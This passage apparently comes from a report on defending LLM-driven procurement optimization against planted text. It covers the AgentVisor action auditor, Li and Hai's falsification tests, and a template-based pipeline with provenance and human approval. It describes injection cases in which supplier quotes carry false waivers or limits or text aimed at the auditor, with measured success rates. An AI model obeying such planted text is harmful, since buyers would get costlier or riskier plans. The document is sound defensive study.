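*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to audit each action an agent proposes. The auditor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a short structured history, but not the outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's job, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as an email's recipient match the request. If a check fails, the auditor returns an explanation of the problem and the agent gets one chance to correct the action.

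Ying and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 0.65%. In tests without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 1.45 percentage points, and tasks took about 1.4 times as long.

The average makes the improvement against indirect attacks hard to judge, because with GPT-4o as the agent, six of the seven attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence. The seventh is more informative, since it succeeded 45.1% of the time without a defence and 0.7% with AgentVisor. The main tests used attacks written by hand. In a much smaller test, Ying and colleagues also tried text aimed at the auditor, and none of it worked.

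If the buyer's request gives the defect limit as 25, the auditor could reject an action that sets it to 40, but it could not verify a price that appears only in a supplier's quote. The history it reads also contains short summaries of earlier results, which could repeat a false number. AgentVisor carries out the agent's corrected action without auditing it again, so it would not catch a mistake in the correction.

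### Testing the role of each number

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, developed a way to test a finished optimization model without knowing the right answer. A language model first reads the problem description and fills in a table with every number, its role and the item it belongs to. In a second pass, a language model writes the formulation, which must refer to these numbers by their labels in the table. A program then inserts the values, changes some of them and solves the model again.

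The possible roles are a capacity, a requirement, a rate, a cost, a reward or a share of a total. Each role limits how the optimal value can respond:

| Number in the purchasing problem | Role | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Defect limit of 25 | Capacity | Raising it cannot increase the cost |
| Total order of 1,000 | Requirement | Raising it cannot reduce the cost |
| A's price of 10 | Cost | Raising it cannot reduce the cost |
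| A's defect rate of 4% | Rate | Raising it cannot reduce the cost |

Suppose the language model reverses the defect constraint, so that the order must contain at least 25 expected defects. If the test raises that limit to 40, no plan is feasible, because no permitted order has more than 32 expected defects. Raising an upper limit should never make a problem infeasible, so the test has found an error.

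Other tests use extreme values. In the purchasing problem, a very high price for A should bring the total cost to 12,200, the cost of buying nothing from A. A formulation that omitted A's price from the objective would give 7,000 however high the price went. Another test sets every requirement to zero, which should give a total of zero if the model has only costs. A third swaps all the numbers of two interchangeable suppliers, which should leave the total cost unchanged.

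Li and Hai prove that a model passes every test if it uses each number only in its stated role. A failed test therefore proves that the model and the table disagree, although one test also requires extreme values large enough for the problem's data. The tests flagged none of 326 correct models, while a version of ReLoop's parameter test flagged 54.9% of them. A full audit took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per model.

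Li and Hai introduced one error at a time into the correct models to measure how many the tests catch. The tests caught 56.1% of the main kinds of formulation error. Some tests apply only when the program can first confirm that certain conditions hold. Where those conditions held, detection of the errors that depend on them rose from 23.5% to 70.0%. The tests also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the optimal value unchanged.

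These results come from models with a trusted reference structure, which a company using a pipeline would normally lack. Li and Hai repeated the experiment without it:

| Error | Caught with the reference structure | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint deleted | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Two limits exchanged | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Cost missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
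| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |

The share of all errors caught fell from 44.5% to 29.2%. The result for deleted constraints follows from how the tests work. With a defect limit of zero, the purchasing problem has no solution, because every supplier delivers some defective units. A formulation without the limit would still have a solution, which would expose the deletion. But the program needs the reference structure to determine that there should be no solution.

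The system also rejects any formulation that leaves out a number from the table, such as a purchasing model that never used the 25. This rule provides some protection, but it does not cover shares of a total. If the buyer had written the cap as 60% of the order instead of 600 units, a formulation could omit the cap without breaking the rule. The rule also does not protect constraints that have no number of their own. In a depot problem, Li and Hai deleted the constraint that stopped one depot from shipping while closed. The optimal cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150, and the tests did not detect the deletion.

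The tests also have mathematical limits. They cannot detect an added constraint that never affects any of the solutions they compare. Usually only the test that swaps suppliers can detect code that multiplies a single price by a fixed factor. Multiplying the whole objective by 2 is undetectable but harmless.

### Why the first pass needs the most protection

After the first pass, Li and Hai treat the table as the only authority on what the numbers mean. The program checks that each value in the table appears in the text, so a false limit of 40 in a supplier's quote would pass this check. If the first pass records 40, the second pass builds a correct model with the wrong limit, and the model passes every test. If planted text leads the first pass to leave out the limit, the rule about unused numbers can't catch the omission because the limit isn't in the table.

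Running the first pass several times and taking a vote, as Li and Hai suggest for ordinary errors, may not help much against an attacker. Voting works best when errors are independent, but Liu and colleagues found that injected text can push most of the answers towards the same wrong result.

The table can be wrong even without an attacker. Li and Hai examined 155 formulations that the tests had flagged although their optimal values were correct. In 119 cases (76.8%), the formulation matched the description and the first pass had mislabelled a number, for example by recording a rate as a requirement. In another 31, the table was also wrong, but the formulation had a different error. Only 5 flags correctly identified the error in the formulation.

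A company could avoid much of this by having a person set the roles in advance. For a recurring purchase, only the values change from month to month.

### A secured purchasing pipeline

In the purchasing problem, such a design could work as follows:

1. The buyer approves a template that contains the objective, every constraint and the limits of 1,000, 25 and 600.
2. A separate language model reads each supplier's quote, without access to the other quotes or any tools, and returns two numbers, the price and the defect rate.
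3. An ordinary program checks that each number is in a plausible range and puts it in the fields of the supplier that sent the quote. It identifies the supplier from the account that submitted the quote, not from a name in the text.
4. The program fills in the template and runs the solver in isolation.
5. If a quote contains a condition with no field in the template, the pipeline sends it to a person with authority over that rule.

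The pipeline also stores the provenance of every number:

| Field | Value | Who may change it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total order | 1,000 | Buyer | Approved purchase request |
| Defect limit | 25 | Buyer's quality manager | Approved template |
| Cap per supplier | 600 | Buyer | Approved template |
| A's price and defect rate | 10 and 4% | Supplier A | A's quote |
| B's price and defect rate | 11 and 2% | Supplier B | B's quote |
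| C's price and defect rate | 14 and 1% | Supplier C | C's quote |

These field-level permissions block all three kinds of tampering when they involve someone else's numbers:

| Attempted change | Result | False value that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A's quote claims that the buyer has waived the defect limit | Blocked, because the limit is in the template | A understates its own defect rate |
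| B's quote gives B's cap as 660 | Blocked, because only the buyer can change the cap | B bids a second time through another company |
| Someone other than C gives C's price as 11 | Blocked, because only C's quote can fill the field | C quotes 11 but adds conditions |

The remaining false values can do just as much harm. If A claims a defect rate of 2.8% instead of 4%, the solver returns the same plan as it would without the defect limit. The buyer expects 24.8 defects and gets 32. But A has made a specific claim about its own product, which the buyer can compare with past deliveries and write into the contract.

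Similarly, B's owners could set up a second company with the same price and defect rate and sell as many units in total as if B's cap had risen to 750. The buyer has to check who owns its suppliers, because the formulation treats each supplier as separate.

A quote may also contain a condition that the template cannot hold, which can lead the solver to a plan that costs more than necessary. Suppose C charges 11 per unit for the first 100 units and 14 per unit for the rest, but the language model returns only 11. The solver orders 500 units from A and 500 from C at a reported cost of 10,500. The true cost is 11,700, while the best plan under C's real terms costs 10,700. The language model therefore needs a way to report that a quote contains more than a simple price, and the program should set that quote aside until someone has read it. An attacker could try to suppress this warning, but only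 for their own quote.

The buyer could still run Li and Hai's tests on the template, with the approved structure as the trusted reference. The plan also needs checking against the approved limits, much as *SiLR*'s action check tests each change to a power grid.

### Approving changes to the rules

The main objection to fixed templates is that companies adopted language models to avoid them. A planner who can write "no overtime limit in March" does not want to wait for a specialist to edit the formulation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. In one of their case studies, an assistant limited to predefined commands is immune to text planted in files, but developers have to do most of the work in advance, and the assistant loses much of its usefulness.

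Only changes to rules need approval. Prices and defect rates can enter the optimization model without anyone reading them, and a language model can still draft the new constraint when a rule changes. The approval request could show the planner's sentence, its source, the proposed constraint and the effect on the plan. For the false waiver in A's quote, the request would show that accepting the waiver would double the order to A, the supplier who sent it. An approval could also expire, so that a waiver for March does not carry over into April.

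This reply is convincing for repeated purchases, where most of the changes are new values in the same model. It is less convincing for systems such as EvoOpt-LLM's editing module, whose sole purpose is to add rules, or for one-off problems that have no template yet. In those cases a person would have to approve nearly everything.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that users struggle to judge technical commands they don't understand. They suggest that showing where each piece of data came from could make review faster and more reliable, which is another reason to store provenance. These are expert judgements, and nobody appears to have measured how often people catch a planted rule in an optimisation model.

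Li and Hai roughly calculate the burden of reviewing flags. On models written by a small language model, their tests raised 1,094 flags, while the ReLoop-style test raised 3,508 and over four times as many false alarms. If reviewing a flag costs one unit, their tests are worth using once a missed error costs more than 1.41 units. The ReLoop-style test has the lower total cost once a missed error costs at least 1.75 units, and a wrong purchasing model would usually cost far more than two short reviews. The calculation therefore seems to favour the ReLoop-style test, unless people review less carefully as false alarms accumulate. It doesn't account for Li and Hai's flags identifying the faulty number, which should make each review quicker.

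Some bad approvals are likely, so the pipeline should also keep records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the text an agent retrieved, the actions it requested, and each approval or denial. If a delivery later contained 32 defective parts, the buyer could check whether someone had approved a higher limit or supplier A had misstated its defect rate.
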